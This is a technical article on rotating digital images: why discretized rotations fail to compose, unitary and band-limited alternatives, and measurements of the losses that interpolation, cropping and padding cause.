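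Many other pixels behave like (3, 0). Two 3-4-5 turns have 25 equally common combinations of remainders, and 8 of these give a different result from a single turn through twice the angle. On the infinite grid, 32 per cent of pixels therefore end up one pixel away from where the single turn puts them.

The opposite rotation, however, undoes a 3-4-5 rotation exactly. Rounding leaves only five possible remainders: (0, 0), (0.4, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.4), (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.4). Rotating any of them back by 53.13 degrees leaves both coordinates below ½ in absolute value, so every pixel rounds back to its starting point. Opposite rotations also cancel exactly for all the other bijective angles.

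### How many pixels one turn loses

For most angles, rounding does lose pixels. Guihéneuf (2015), in *Discretizations of Isometries*, measures the loss by the injectivity rate, the fraction of grid points that receive at least one pixel, taken over larger and larger regions. For a turn by θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the formula is

1 − (cos θ + sin θ − 1)².

The formula comes from a simple drawing. Around every rotated pixel position, draw a square of side 1 with its sides parallel to the axes. A grid point receives a pixel exactly when it lies in one of these squares. The rotated positions form a tilted grid, so four neighbouring squares have their centres at

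(0, 0), (cos θ, sin θ), (−sin θ, cos θ) and (cos θ − sin θ, cos θ + sin θ).

The second and third squares leave a horizontal gap of cos θ + sin θ − 1, and the first and fourth leave a vertical gap of the same size. The four squares therefore surround an uncovered square hole with sides of this length, and there is one such hole per unit of area. If sin θ or cos θ is irrational, the grid points are spread evenly relative to the tilted grid, so the fraction of them that fall into holes equals the area of a hole.

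| Angle | Grid points that receive no pixel |
|---|---|
| 1° | 0.03% |
| 10° | 2.5% |
| 20° | 7.9% |
| 30° | 13.4% |
| 45° | 17.2% |

An equal share of grid points receives two pixels, since there are as many pixels as grid points.

The formula also applies to nearest-neighbour rotation in ordinary software, because the program reads the source pixels at the grid points that a digitized rotation by −θ reaches. Even before cropping, rotating a large image by 30 degrees skips about 13 per cent of the source pixels, and rotating it by 45 degrees skips about 17 per cent. Roughly as many source pixels appear twice in the output. The program copies values intact, but changing a skipped pixel has no effect on the rotated image.

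When both sine and cosine are rational, the formula can be wrong. For rotation by either acute angle of a 3-4-5 triangle, it predicts a loss of 16 per cent, but nothing is lost. The remainders take only five values, and none of them lies in a hole.

### What is left after many turns

Guihéneuf's main theorem is that when the digitized rotations in a generic sequence are applied one after another, the fraction of grid points still occupied tends to zero as the number of rotations grows.

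A sequence of rotations is generic here if, for every ε > 0, it belongs to an open and dense set of sequences that eventually leave less than a fraction ε of the grid occupied. Such a set exists for every ε. Dense means that every sequence has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open means that each member stays in the set under small enough changes. Two sequences are close if each rotation in one is close to the corresponding rotation in the other.

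The theorem therefore allows exceptions, such as repeated quarter turns or repeated 3-4-5 turns, which never lose a pixel. It also doesn't settle what happens in any particular sequence, such as 45-degree turns repeated forever. Sequences that repeat a single angle are so rare among all sequences that every one of them could be an exception.

"Generic" also does not mean "with probability one", because a generic set can have probability zero. Guihéneuf leaves open the case of angles drawn independently at random. The evidence for that case is a simulation of 50 random sequences of 200 rotations each, in which the average occupied fraction kept falling towards zero, though not exponentially.

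The proof tracks pairs of occupied points. If a fixed fraction of the grid is occupied, some short difference vector v must occur between many pairs of occupied points. After a digitized rotation, the difference between the two points in each pair is one of the grid points around the rotated vector R_θ v. How often each difference occurs depends on the same weights as in bilinear interpolation. Unless R_θ v is a grid point, one of these differences is shorter than v, and a definite fraction of the pairs end up with that difference.

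The squared length of the difference between two pixels is a whole number, so it can shrink only finitely many times before it reaches zero, when the pixels coincide and one is lost. Small adjustments to the angles keep R_θ v from landing exactly on the grid and keep the remainders evenly spread. The occupied fraction then falls by a definite factor after a limited number of turns, and repeating the argument shows that it tends to zero. *A Minkowski Theorem for Meyer Sets* (Guihéneuf and Joly, 2016) extends the geometric result behind the choice of v to more general point sets.

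Guihéneuf illustrates the loss with a photograph that became very blurred after repeated random rotations in the image editor Gimp. Gimp used linear interpolation for these rotations, so the blur comes from averaging, which the theorem does not cover. The occupied fraction also cannot reach zero on a finite image, because the centre pixel always stays in place.

### Bijective substitutes

If rounding loses pixels at most angles, one can instead look for a pixel permutation that approximates the rotation. *2D Bijective rigid rotation* (Breuils, Coeurjolly and Lachaud, 2025) compares several ways to build one.

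**Quasi-shears** use the fact that an ideal rotation is a product of three shears:

1. Move each point horizontally by −y tan(θ/2).
2. Move it vertically by x sin θ.
3. Move it horizontally by −y tan(θ/2) again, using the new y.

Rounding each shift to a whole number moves all the pixels in a row or column by the same whole-pixel distance. No two pixels can land in the same position, so the resulting map is bijective at every angle.

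To rotate an image by θ degrees, a **circle-wise shift** divides the grid into rings one pixel wide around the centre. Within a ring of n pixels, it sorts the pixels by direction from the centre and moves each one round the ring by nθ/360 places, rounded to a whole number.

**Reflection products** build rotations from pairs of mirror reflections. Reflections in some mirror lines remain bijective after rounding. Breuils and colleagues combine four such reflections to approximate a given angle, choosing the combination from a precomputed table. An older method reflects twice in digital lines (lines drawn on the pixel grid) and needs no table.

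**Optimal transport** matches the grid points to the rotated positions to minimize the sum of squared distances. This gives the lowest average error, but a 201×201 image takes more than 100 seconds. Solving the problem separately within rings a few pixels wide, and storing the solutions, makes the method usable.

Breuils and colleagues measured how far each method places a pixel from its ideal rotated position. Reflection products generally had the lowest average errors among the practical methods, and their worst-case error on a 201×201 image was about 1.5 pixels. Quasi-shears had similar worst-case errors, which hardly changed as images grew to 1000×1000. Circle-wise shifts had large worst-case errors that grew with the image.

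They also tested whether the methods keep the regions of an image apart. They divided a 65×65 image into regions, removed the pixels along the borders and rotated the rest by every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90. Then they counted false contacts, meaning pairs of pixels from different regions that became neighbours.

| Method | Time for a 201×201 image | False contacts at the worst angle |
|---|---|---|
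| Quasi-shears | 2.7 ms | 4 |
| Four-reflection products | 3.8 ms, after 5.3 s of preparation | 3 |
| Two digital-line reflections | 43.5 ms | 36 |
| Circle-wise shifts | 3.5 ms | 15 |
| Optimal transport in rings two pixels wide | 15.9 ms, after about 7 minutes of preparation | 2 |

The finite-set proof shows that none of these methods composes exactly for all angles, because each keeps a pixel within a fixed distance of the centre.

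Quasi-shear rotations do not compose correctly, even for pixels next to the centre. Two 45-degree turns send (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (0, 2), while a single 90-degree turn sends it to (0, 1). The opposite turn does undo a quasi-shear rotation, apart from ties in the rounding, because it reverses the same three quasi-shears.

When a rotation is composed from reflections, the total angle does not determine the map. Breuils and colleagues give two pairs of reflections that add up to the same angle but move pixels differently. From about 13 million sequences of four reflections, they keep the one with the smallest error for each of roughly 100,000 distinct angles. This does not ensure that composing the sequences for two angles gives the same map as the sequence kept for their sum. Optimal transport has the same weakness, because it finds the best matching for each angle separately.

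Circle-wise shifts come closest to composing, since shifts within one ring add up, but rounding to whole places still introduces errors. In the ring nearest the centre, which has 8 pixels, two 20-degree turns change nothing, while one 40-degree turn moves every pixel by one place, as with nearest-neighbour rotation of the nine-pixel image. Two successive turns never differ from the single turn by more than one place in any ring. But the next two rings have 16 and 20 pixels, and only multiples of 90 degrees shift all three rings by whole numbers of places without rounding.

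Even this small error severely restricts an exactly invariant score. The shift of a ring with n pixels jumps from 0 to 1 place at 180/n degrees. Suppose a program turns a disc-shaped image by slightly more than this angle and then back by slightly less. If n is the largest ring size in the image, rings of that size end up one place further on, and all other rings return to where they started. By repeating this for the smaller sizes in descending order, and undoing any unwanted movement of larger rings, the program can turn the rings of each size independently.

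A score that stays the same under circle-wise shifts by every angle must therefore stay the same when rings of different sizes rotate relative to each other. It would be the same for a photograph of a face and for the scrambled picture made by rotating its rings this way. Each shift preserves all the information in the image, but a score that is exactly invariant to every shift cannot depend on how most of the rings line up.

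## Rotations of pixel arrays that do form a group

Kurt Bernardo Wolf, Luis Edgar Vicent, Alejandro Urzúa and colleagues in Mexico constructed a rotation for N×N images with real-valued pixels, which the finite-set proof does not cover. Their rotation composes exactly at every angle. It differs from the rotation in an image editor in several ways, most of them unavoidable.

### Rotating modes instead of pixels

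In polar coordinates, with distance r and direction φ, ideal rotation by θ only multiplies a picture of the form g(r)e^{imφ}, where m is a whole number, by the phase e^{−imθ}. If N² such pictures formed an orthonormal basis for N×N images, rotating an image would take just N² multiplications. Sampling them at the pixels does not give an orthonormal basis, so the Mexican group builds discrete substitutes.

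The construction, which Urzúa and Wolf (2022), in *Unitary rotation of pixellated polychromatic images*, set out in full, begins with a single row of N = 2j + 1 pixels, numbered q = −j, …, j. The row has N modes,

Ψₙ(q) = (−1)ⁿ 2^{−j} √(C(2j, n) C(2j, j+q)) Kₙ(j+q), n = 0, …, N−1,

where C is a binomial coefficient and Kₙ is a polynomial of degree n, named after the mathematician Kravchuk. The modes are discrete counterparts of the states of a quantum harmonic oscillator, which are bell curves multiplied by polynomials. For three pixels they are

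Ψ₀ = (0.5, 0.707, 0.5), Ψ₁ = (−0.707, 0, 0.707), Ψ₂ = (0.5, −0.707, 0.5).

Each mode has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The N² products Ψₐ(u)Ψ_b(v) therefore form an orthonormal basis for N×N images.

In the continuous oscillator, rotation mixes only products with the same total a + b. Wolf and Alieva (2008), in *Rotation and gyration of finite two-dimensional modes*, apply the continuous oscillator's mixing coefficients to the finite modes. For total 1, this gives

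Ψ₁(u)Ψ₀(v) → cos θ Ψ₁(u)Ψ₀(v) + sin θ Ψ₀(u)Ψ₁(v),

Ψ₀(u)Ψ₁(v) → −sin θ Ψ₁(u)Ψ₀(v) + cos θ Ψ₀(u)Ψ₁(v).

The rotation then multiplies the combination Ψ₁(u)Ψ₀(v) + iΨ₀(u)Ψ₁(v) by e^{−iθ}, as it would a continuous picture with m = 1. The other totals have similar combinations.

For each total mode number above N − 1, the grid has fewer modes than the continuous oscillator. But Krötzsch, Uriostegui and Wolf (2014) point out in *Unitary rotations in two-, three-, and D-dimensional Cartesian data arrays* that these upper modes repeat the lower ones multiplied by a checkerboard of signs. Each upper mode can therefore take the same m as its lower partner.

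### Why it composes

Put the N² combined modes into the columns of a matrix V, and let D_θ be the diagonal matrix of phases e^{−imθ}. The rotation is

U_θ = V D_θ V*,

where V* is the conjugate transpose of V. Reading from the right, V* expands the image in modes, D_θ multiplies each mode by its phase, and V converts the result back to pixels. Because the modes are orthonormal and there are as many of them as pixels, V*V and VV* both equal the identity matrix I. All the group properties follow:

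- U₀ = V I V* = I.
- U_α U_β = V D_α V*V D_β V* = V D_α D_β V* = U_{α+β}.
- U_{−θ} U_θ = U₀ = I.

Since every m is a whole number, rotation by 360 degrees is also the identity. Real images stay real because the modes for m and −m are complex conjugates. The matrix is unitary, so it preserves the length of every image.

In the nine-pixel example, the bright pixel at (1, 0) has a total-1 part of 0.5 Ψ₁(u)Ψ₀(v). A 45-degree turn changes this to 0.354 Ψ₁(u)Ψ₀(v) + 0.354 Ψ₀(u)Ψ₁(v). Treating the other totals in the same way and adding up gives the following values:

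| Pixel | Bilinear, one turn | Unitary, one turn | Bilinear, two turns | Unitary, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.043 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.379 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.586 | 0.25 | 0.121 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.121 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −0.104 | 0.043 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −0.104 | 0 | 0 |

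After one turn, the unitary result looks worse than the bilinear one, with brightness on the far side of the image and negative values at four pixels. A second turn cancels both and leaves exactly 1 at (0, 1).

Exactly invariant scores are also far less restricted here than under bilinear rotation. A turn multiplies each mode's coefficient by a phase, which has size 1, so the coefficient's squared size is a continuous score that no turn changes.

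### Ripples, clipping and cost

On larger grids, the stray values appear as ripples. Urzúa and Wolf rotated a white letter R on a black 50×50 background by 45 degrees and found ripples around the letter, with values below 0 and above 1. *Unitary rotation and gyration of pixellated images on rectangular screens* (Urzúa and Wolf, 2015) reports an earlier test, in which two successive 30-degree rotations of a letter F on a 41×25 grid gave values from −0.31 to 1.38.

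Urzúa and Wolf studied the ripples by rotating two patterns by 22.5 and 45 degrees. One was a bright line one pixel wide, on grids of up to 51×51, and the other was a straight edge between black and white, on grids of up to 50×50. The ripples ran parallel to the line or edge. They resemble the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when a sum of finitely many waves approximates a jump. That overshoot stays at about 9 per cent no matter how many waves are added, but the ripples weakened as the grid grew.

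Rotation can change even a uniform image. On a 5×5 grid where every pixel is 1, a 45-degree rotation gives 1.21 at the middle of each side and 0.84 at the corners. A uniform 3×3 image stays uniform.

A screen cannot show values outside [0, 1], so a program can clip them to this range. Clipping gives a clearer picture but loses information. If the program clips the nine-pixel image after the first turn, the second turn gives 0.854 at (0, 1) instead of 1. This is much closer to 1 than the 0.379 from bilinear interpolation, but composition is no longer exact.

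The other remedy is to rescale the image so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The program can recover the original values if it stores the two extremes. But the black centre of the nine-pixel image becomes grey, with the value 0.293, and the next rotation has to start from the unscaled data. Rounding to 8 bits rules out exact composition under either remedy, by the finite-set proof.

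The unitary rotation is also slow, because each output pixel can depend on every input pixel. For a 50×50 image, the matrix has 6.25 million entries, while bilinear interpolation needs at most 10,000 non-zero weights. The number of operations for an N×N image grows as N⁴, so a 1000×1000 image takes about a trillion multiplications. Urzúa and Wolf recall that an earlier program took about 78 hours for a 61×37 image, while their newer one takes about 250 seconds for a 52×52 image.

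### Is it the only one?

The group law allows unitary rotations of pixel images other than Urzúa and Wolf's, which they describe as the only one. For any orthogonal matrix Q, the matrices Q U_θ Qᵀ are also unitary and satisfy the same three conditions. If Q shuffles the pixels at random, rotating a photograph by 30 degrees this way would make it unrecognizable, but twelve such rotations would restore it perfectly. One can also construct such matrices by taking any orthonormal basis, grouping some of its vectors into pairs, and rotating each pair by its own whole-number multiple of θ.

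Their rotation is unique only if it is also required to use the Kravchuk modes, keep the total a + b fixed, and mix modes with the continuous oscillator's coefficients. Because of the last requirement, a smooth image on a large grid appears to turn. As the grid grows, the Kravchuk modes approach the continuous ones, for which these coefficients produce ideal rotation.

Even the geometry does not require Kravchuk modes. One could sample the continuous oscillator's functions at the pixels, make the samples orthonormal, and apply the same coefficients to get another unitary rotation with the same geometric basis. The word "only" is therefore justified within the finite-oscillator model, but not for pixel images in general.

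On grids with an odd number of pixels per side, the Kravchuk rotation makes a 90-degree turn by simply permuting the pixels, as ordinary software does. On a 50×50 grid, no linear rotation of real-valued images can do this and also compose exactly. A 90-degree turn would have to equal two 45-degree turns, so its determinant would be a square and could not be negative. But the pixel permutation moves the 2,500 pixels in 625 cycles of four, and each cycle contributes a factor of −1, so its determinant is −1. The rotation in the 50×50 experiment composes exactly at all angles, so its 90-degree turn cannot be the pixel permutation that ordinary software performs.

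### Band-limited images on an infinite grid

A second exact rotation uses ordinary geometry but needs an infinite grid. Any reasonable picture is a sum of waves, and a grid can represent waves of up to half a cycle per pixel along each axis. These frequencies form a square. Suppose that a picture contains only frequencies in the disc inside this square, so that no wave in any direction exceeds half a cycle per pixel. The sampling theorem then recovers the whole picture f from its pixel values x:

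f(u, v) = Σ x(k, l) sinc(u − k) sinc(v − l), with sinc(t) = sin(πt)/(πt) and sinc(0) = 1.

Rotating a picture rotates its waves but leaves the disc containing their frequencies unchanged, so the rotated picture can also be recovered from its pixel values. A program that computes f at the donor positions with this formula performs ideal rotation exactly, and the resulting rotations of the pixel values obey the group law. The map from the plane back to an array is injective for this restricted class of pictures.

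Frequencies must be restricted to the disc because rotation can make a wave in a corner of the frequency square indistinguishable from another wave. For example, a diagonal wave of 0.6 cycles per pixel fits into a corner. A 45-degree turn aligns it with an axis, where its pixel values are the same as those of a wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel. Turning a diagonal wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel gives the same values, so the turn erases the difference between the two diagonal waves. The corners make up about 21 per cent of the square.

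The only finite image in this class is an all-black one. If an image is black outside some frame, its spectrum is a finite sum of smooth waves in the frequency variables, and such a sum cannot be zero throughout the corners of the square unless it is zero everywhere. Cropping a rotated image to the frame therefore introduces frequencies outside the disc. Repeating the image periodically does not solve this, because the rotated pattern generally no longer repeats along the rows and columns of the frame.

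*Fully Reversible Image Rotation by 1-D Filtering* (Condat and Van De Ville, 2008) shows that rotation can still be exactly reversible in a finite frame. The method rotates an image by three shears, as in the quasi-shear method, but shifts each row or column by fractions of a pixel, using filters that change the phase of each wave but not its strength. With wrap-around borders, the opposite rotation restores the image exactly, but cropping destroys this property.

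Composition fails even without cropping. Nine turns of 40 degrees should restore the original image, but on six 512×512 images the peak signal-to-noise ratio was between 30.0 and 41.0 decibels with sinc shears and between 23.1 and 31.6 with bilinear interpolation. Krötzsch and colleagues also found that their unitary rotations of pixel cubes are reversible but do not generally compose. *Arbitrary unitary rotation of three-dimensional pixellated images* (Urzúa and Wolf, 2022) later gives a construction whose rotations do compose.

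### Polar grids

On a polar grid with n equally spaced points on each ring, a rotation by 360/n degrees moves every value one place around its ring. These shifts compose exactly, copy values without averaging, and lose no values at the border. They form the group Cₙ of n rotations, so a grid with 360 points per ring has an exact rotation for every whole degree.

Wolf and Vicent (2011), in *The Fourier U(2) Group and Separation of Discrete Variables*, use a different polar grid, with 1, 3, 5, … points on successive rings. With N rings, it has N² points, as many as an N×N image. A ring of 2ρ + 1 points shifts by whole places only at multiples of 360/(2ρ + 1) degrees. At other angles, each new value is a weighted sum of all the values on the ring, with weights

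sin((ρ + ½)δ) / ((2ρ + 1) sin(δ/2)),

where δ is the angle between the stored point and the donor position. The weight is 1 at δ = 0. This rule composes exactly at every angle, but some weights are negative, so ripples return. Only a full turn shifts every ring by whole places, since the rings of three and five points already have no smaller angle in common.

Cameras deliver square grids, however. Let C be the matrix that converts a square image to polar form, B the matrix that converts it back, and S_α the polar rotation. Rotating a square image by β and then by α gives

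(B S_α C)(B S_β C) = B S_α (CB) S_β C.

This equals B S_{α+β} C in general only if CB, the conversion from polar to square and back, leaves the polar array unchanged. With ordinary interpolation, CB blurs the image, so the composition error returns. Keeping the image in polar form avoids repeated conversion, but the exact symmetry then applies to the polar array, not the square image. If someone rotates the square image before the first conversion, the resulting polar array is generally not an exact shift of the original one.

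Wolf and Vicent give a unitary conversion for their grid, which makes CB the identity. The conversion mixes all the pixels and requires storing about a million numbers for a 32×32 image. Combined with rotation on the polar grid, it reproduces their unitary rotation of the square image, including the ripples.

### Which properties can go together

A rotation that composes exactly at every angle cannot use local interpolation. If a linear rotation of a finite array composes exactly and varies continuously with the angle, each entry of its matrix is a finite sum of terms c e^{imθ} with integer m. Such a sum is zero either at every angle or at only finitely many angles per turn.

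Now suppose that each output pixel uses only stored pixels within a distance d of its donor, and consider a stored pixel more than d from the centre. For any output pixel, the donor is more than d from this stored pixel over some range of angles. The corresponding matrix entry is zero throughout that range, and so must be zero at every angle. The stored pixel therefore never affects any output, even at 0 degrees, which contradicts the identity condition. Long-range dependence is thus not specific to the Kravchuk modes.

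Linear rotations of this kind cannot keep all values within [0, 1] either. The images with values in this range form a cube with one dimension per pixel, and its corners are the images made only of 0s and 1s. If the rotations kept all values in range, each rotation and its inverse would map the cube into itself, so each rotation would map the cube onto itself. An invertible linear map of a cube onto itself sends corners to corners, so the rotations would act on a finite set of images. By the finite-set proof, they would leave every corner unchanged, including every image with a single white pixel. By linearity, they would then leave every image unchanged.

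Giving up linearity makes it possible to keep all pixel values within [0, 1]. One such method subtracts ½ from every pixel, applies U_θ, rescales the result so that its largest absolute value is the same as before the turn, and then adds ½ back. The turns still compose exactly, because the rescaling depends only on a maximum that every turn preserves. However, the rescaling changes the contrast across the whole image. In the nine-pixel example, the black centre rises to 0.167 after 45 degrees and returns to 0 after 90.

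| Rotation | Local | Values stay in [0, 1] | Finite frame | Composes exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, black padding | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Quarter turns of a square image | yes | yes | yes | yes, for 4 angles |
| Shifts on a polar grid with n points per ring | yes | yes | yes | yes, for n angles |
| Unitary (Kravchuk) | no | no | yes | yes, for all angles |
| Unitary, rescaled around mid-grey | no | yes | yes | yes, for all angles |
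| Sinc interpolation, frequencies in the disc | no | no | no | yes, for all angles |

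## Measurements of what resampling, cropping and padding destroy

Most image software interpolates from a few nearby pixels, so its rotations cannot compose exactly at every angle. Interpolation weakens fine detail, cropping removes parts of the picture near its corners, and padding fills the gaps with values the camera never recorded.

### How interpolation weakens fine detail

Take a row of pixels that holds a wave whose phase advances by ω radians per pixel. The finest possible wave has ω = π and alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Linear interpolation at a fraction a of the way from one pixel to the next multiplies the wave by (1−a) + a e^{iω}. The squared size of this factor is

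1 − 4a(1−a) sin²(ω/2).

Halfway between two pixels, at a = ½, the size of the factor is cos(ω/2).

| Length of one wave | Contrast left at a half-pixel offset |
|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 98% |
| 8 pixels | 92% |
| 4 pixels | 71% |
| 3 pixels | 50% |
| 2 pixels | 0% |

With linear interpolation, a half-pixel offset turns alternating black and white pixels into uniform grey. Bilinear interpolation applies one attenuation factor along the rows and another along the columns.

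In a rotation, the offset a varies across the image. If a program rotates vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, by 1 degree, a changes by sin 1° ≈ 0.017 from one row to the next, and the stripes keep a fraction |1 − 2a| of their contrast. They stay sharp where a is 0, fade to uniform grey about 29 rows below that, and are sharp again at 57 rows.

White noise, in which every pixel varies independently with the same variance σ², gives a single figure for the loss. A bilinear output pixel is a weighted sum of four such values, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

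σ² (1 − 2a + 2a²)(1 − 2b + 2b²).

After bilinear interpolation, the noise variance at a pixel is σ² if its source position falls exactly on a pixel and σ²/4 if it falls midway between four. When the offsets are spread evenly, the factor for each axis averages 2/3, so one rotation cuts the noise variance to 4/9 (about 44 per cent) of its original value on average.

By the same calculation, Keys' cubic convolution, a common form of bicubic interpolation, retains 66 per cent of the variance, and cubic splines retain 76 per cent. Nearest-neighbour interpolation leaves the variance unchanged because it copies values, though it skips some pixels and duplicates others.

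In a large image, the 4/9 figure hardly depends on the angle. The nine-pixel example lost less at small angles because all its offsets were small. But in a 512×512 image, a 1-degree turn moves the middle of each side by about 4.5 pixels, so every offset between 0 and 1 occurs many times.

A second rotation removes a smaller share of the noise variance than the first, because the first has already weakened the finest detail. In a large image, two bilinear rotations by 24 degrees leave 25 per cent of the noise variance, while a single rotation by 48 degrees leaves 44 per cent. The composition error can therefore be detected from the noise level alone.

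### Fifteen turns by 24 degrees

Photographs lose much less than white noise because most of their variation is coarse. In *Image Interpolation and Resampling*, Thévenaz, Blu and Unser measured the loss by rotating two images through a full circle in 15 steps of 24 degrees, applying each step to the output of the previous one. One image was a pattern of concentric rings that get finer towards the centre, and the other was Lena, a standard test photograph. They used floating-point numbers to exclude rounding and compared only the central square to limit border effects.

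The signal-to-noise ratio is the energy of the original image divided by the energy of the error. Each increase of 10 decibels multiplies this ratio by 10.

| Interpolation | Rings | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 4.96 dB | 18.57 dB |
| Bilinear | 7.13 dB | 21.98 dB |
| Keys' cubic convolution | 15.00 dB | 28.16 dB |
| Cubic spline | 23.22 dB | 31.98 dB |
| Cubic o-Moms | 32.76 dB | 34.29 dB |
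| Seventh-degree spline | 44.69 dB | 36.05 dB |

On the Lena image, the typical error after the full circle was about 8 per cent of the typical pixel value with bilinear interpolation and 1.6 per cent with the seventh-degree spline. The spline took about five times as long per turn.

Splines do this by first sharpening the whole image with a filter, then averaging the sharpened values with smooth weights. The filter makes the resulting surface pass exactly through the original pixel values. Cubic o-Moms work the same way, with weights designed to minimize the error on smooth images.

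A wider kernel is not always better. Thévenaz and colleagues also tried sinc interpolation cut off after four pixels, and the ratio fell to −0.54 dB for the rings, so the error had more energy than the picture. The weights of a truncated sinc do not add up to 1, so every turn changes the average brightness. Without this crude truncation, sinc filters work well. In *Convolution-Based Interpolation for Fast, High-Quality Rotation of Images* (1995), Unser, Thévenaz and Yaroslavsky built rotations from three passes of one-dimensional filtering and got the best quality with the sinc version, computed by Fourier transform.

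Interpolation methods also differ in where their errors appear. *Interpolation Revisited* (Thévenaz, Blu and Unser, 2000) repeated the 15 turns on a CT scan and subtracted the original from the result. Nearest-neighbour interpolation left noise all over the scan, while the bilinear errors were mostly near edges.

Even linear interpolation can be improved with little extra computation. Ordinary linear interpolation joins neighbouring pixel values with straight lines, so the resulting curve bends at the pixels. Blu, Thévenaz and Unser (2004), in *Linear Interpolation Revitalized*, moved the bends about a fifth of a pixel to one side and chose their heights so that the curve still passes through the pixel values. In the same 15-turn test on Lena, this removed most of the blur and came close to Keys' cubic convolution, but it caused some overshoot at sharp edges.

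### Turning there and back

Roegel (2009), in *The eroding rotation*, rotated a photograph of a house by 1 degree and back, and repeated this up to 80 times with a standard Linux program. After one round trip, the change was practically invisible. After 20, the window frames seemed to undulate, and after 80, the picture was badly degraded. Roegel concludes that archives should scan pictures straight instead of rotating the files afterward.

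Briand (2019), in *Reversibility Error of Image Interpolation Methods*, measured the error left after transforming an image once and then applying the inverse. The test used 1,000 random perspective distortions that moved each corner of the image by at most one pixel along each axis. These distortions require the same kind of interpolation as rotations. Briand left out a wide margin to exclude border effects. The table gives the root-mean-square error in grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, for an ordinary photograph and for Baboon, a test image full of fine fur.

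| Interpolation | Ordinary photograph | Baboon |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 2.36 | 10.87 |
| Bicubic | 1.11 | 6.82 |
| Cubic spline | 0.71 | 4.98 |
| Spline of order 11 | 0.33 | 2.52 |
| Best combined method | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The best method splits the image into a nearly periodic part and a very smooth part, then doubles the resolution of the periodic part by Fourier transform before applying the order-11 spline. Saving an image in 8 bits rounds it to whole grey levels, which causes an error of about 0.29. The best method's round-trip error is smaller than this on the ordinary photograph, but more than twice as large on Baboon.

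### What better kernels cannot restore

A better kernel helps only if the program uses it for the rotation itself. After a bilinear rotation has weakened the fine detail, a later rotation with splines preserves what is left but does not restore the rest. Without rounding, the loss can sometimes be undone, since the 45-degree rotation of nine pixels had an exact inverse. Thévenaz and colleagues therefore go too far, for unrounded images, in saying that the loss from linear interpolation cannot be compensated. But an inverse has to amplify whatever interpolation weakened. To undo a half-pixel shift, it would have to divide each wave by cos(ω/2), which greatly magnifies rounding errors in the finest waves and is impossible at ω = π.

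No kernel can recover the fine diagonal waves that a rotation makes indistinguishable from coarser ones. This may be why the results for Lena level off near 36 decibels while those for the rings keep rising. Briand's results also suggest that much of the error is in the highest frequencies, since removing the top 1 per cent of frequencies along each axis from the error image reduced the best method's error on the ordinary photograph from 0.08 to 0.03.

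Repeated interpolation also adds new errors for a geometric reason. Bilinear interpolation builds a surface with creases along the rows and columns of the grid. After a rotation, those creases run at an angle, and bilinear interpolation on the new grid cannot reproduce them. It builds a different surface through the new pixel values, and the next rotation starts from that surface.

### Cropping

Suppose a picture is a square with sides of length 1, and a program turns it by θ, between 0 and 90 degrees, inside a fixed frame of the same size. Each corner of the turned square sticks out of the frame as a right triangle whose longest side lies on the frame's edge. Its height above that edge is

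h = (sin θ + cos θ − 1)/2.

Its shorter sides are h/sin θ and h/cos θ, so its area is h²/(2 sin θ cos θ). Since 2 sin θ cos θ = (sin θ + cos θ)² − 1, the four triangles together have the area

(sin θ + cos θ − 1)/(sin θ + cos θ + 1),

and the share of the picture that stays in the frame is

2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ).

| Angle | Share that stays in the frame |
|---|---|
| 1° | 99.1% |
| 5° | 96.0% |
| 10° | 92.7% |
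| 20° | 87.7% |
| 30° | 84.5% |
| 45° | 82.8% |

The same formula explains why two 45-degree turns differ from one 90-degree turn even with perfect interpolation. The first 45-degree turn pushes 17.2 per cent of the picture out of the frame, and the second cannot restore it, whereas a 90-degree turn maps the frame onto itself and loses nothing. In a 512×512 image, each corner loses a triangle with two sides of about 150 pixels.

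More turns crop more of the image, because a point survives only if it stays inside the frame at every stage. After 15 turns of 24 degrees, the surviving region is a 60-sided polygon that covers 78.6 per cent of the square, so the cumulative experiments could not compare whole images.

Enlarging the frame to fit the rotated image avoids cropping but does not make the rotations compose. Two 45-degree rotations enlarge a 512×512 image to about 1024×1024 pixels, while one 90-degree rotation leaves it at 512×512.

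A circular mask works better. The largest disc that fits in the square covers π/4 of it, or 78.5 per cent, and every rotation about the centre maps the disc onto itself. Ideal rotations of a picture restricted to the disc therefore compose exactly. The mask keeps less of the picture than the square frame does at any single angle, and it discards 21.5 per cent even at zero rotation. But only points in the disc stay inside the frame at every angle, so no larger region would work for all rotations.

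On a pixel grid, the mask still leaves a small error at its rim. If the program blackens everything outside the disc after the first turn, interpolation in the second turn mixes some of that black into the pixels just inside. The darkened rim spreads inwards with each turn. Keeping real image content in a margin around the disc delays this.

### Padding

The frame has room for as much as it loses, so at 45 degrees a padding rule has to fill 17.2 per cent of the output. The common rules differ in what they put there:

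| Padding rule | Content of the empty corners | New sharp edges | Uniform picture stays uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | nothing | yes | no |
| Repeated edge | streaks of border pixels | no | yes |
| Mirror image | a reflection of nearby content | no | yes |
| Wrap-around | content from the opposite side | usually | yes |

With black padding, a 45-degree turn lowers the average brightness of a uniform picture from 200 to 166. The other padding rules avoid this, but they can show an object near the border twice or smear it across a corner. Thévenaz and colleagues prefer mirroring because it uses only values already in the image and creates no jump at the border.

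None of these padding rules restores the content lost from the input's corners. At 45 degrees, the output's corners map back to points outside the input, beyond the middle of each side. Edge padding and mirroring fill them from the middle of the same side, and wrap-around fills them from the middle of the opposite side. Since none of the three uses the input's corners, the content there could be anything, apart from a strip about a pixel wide, without changing the rotated image, so no later processing can recover it.

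Wrap-around preserves some content at small angles, where much of what leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. But after a rotation by θ and back, most of this content is displaced by 2 sin(θ/2) times the image width. For a 1-degree rotation of an image 512 pixels wide, that is about 9 pixels.

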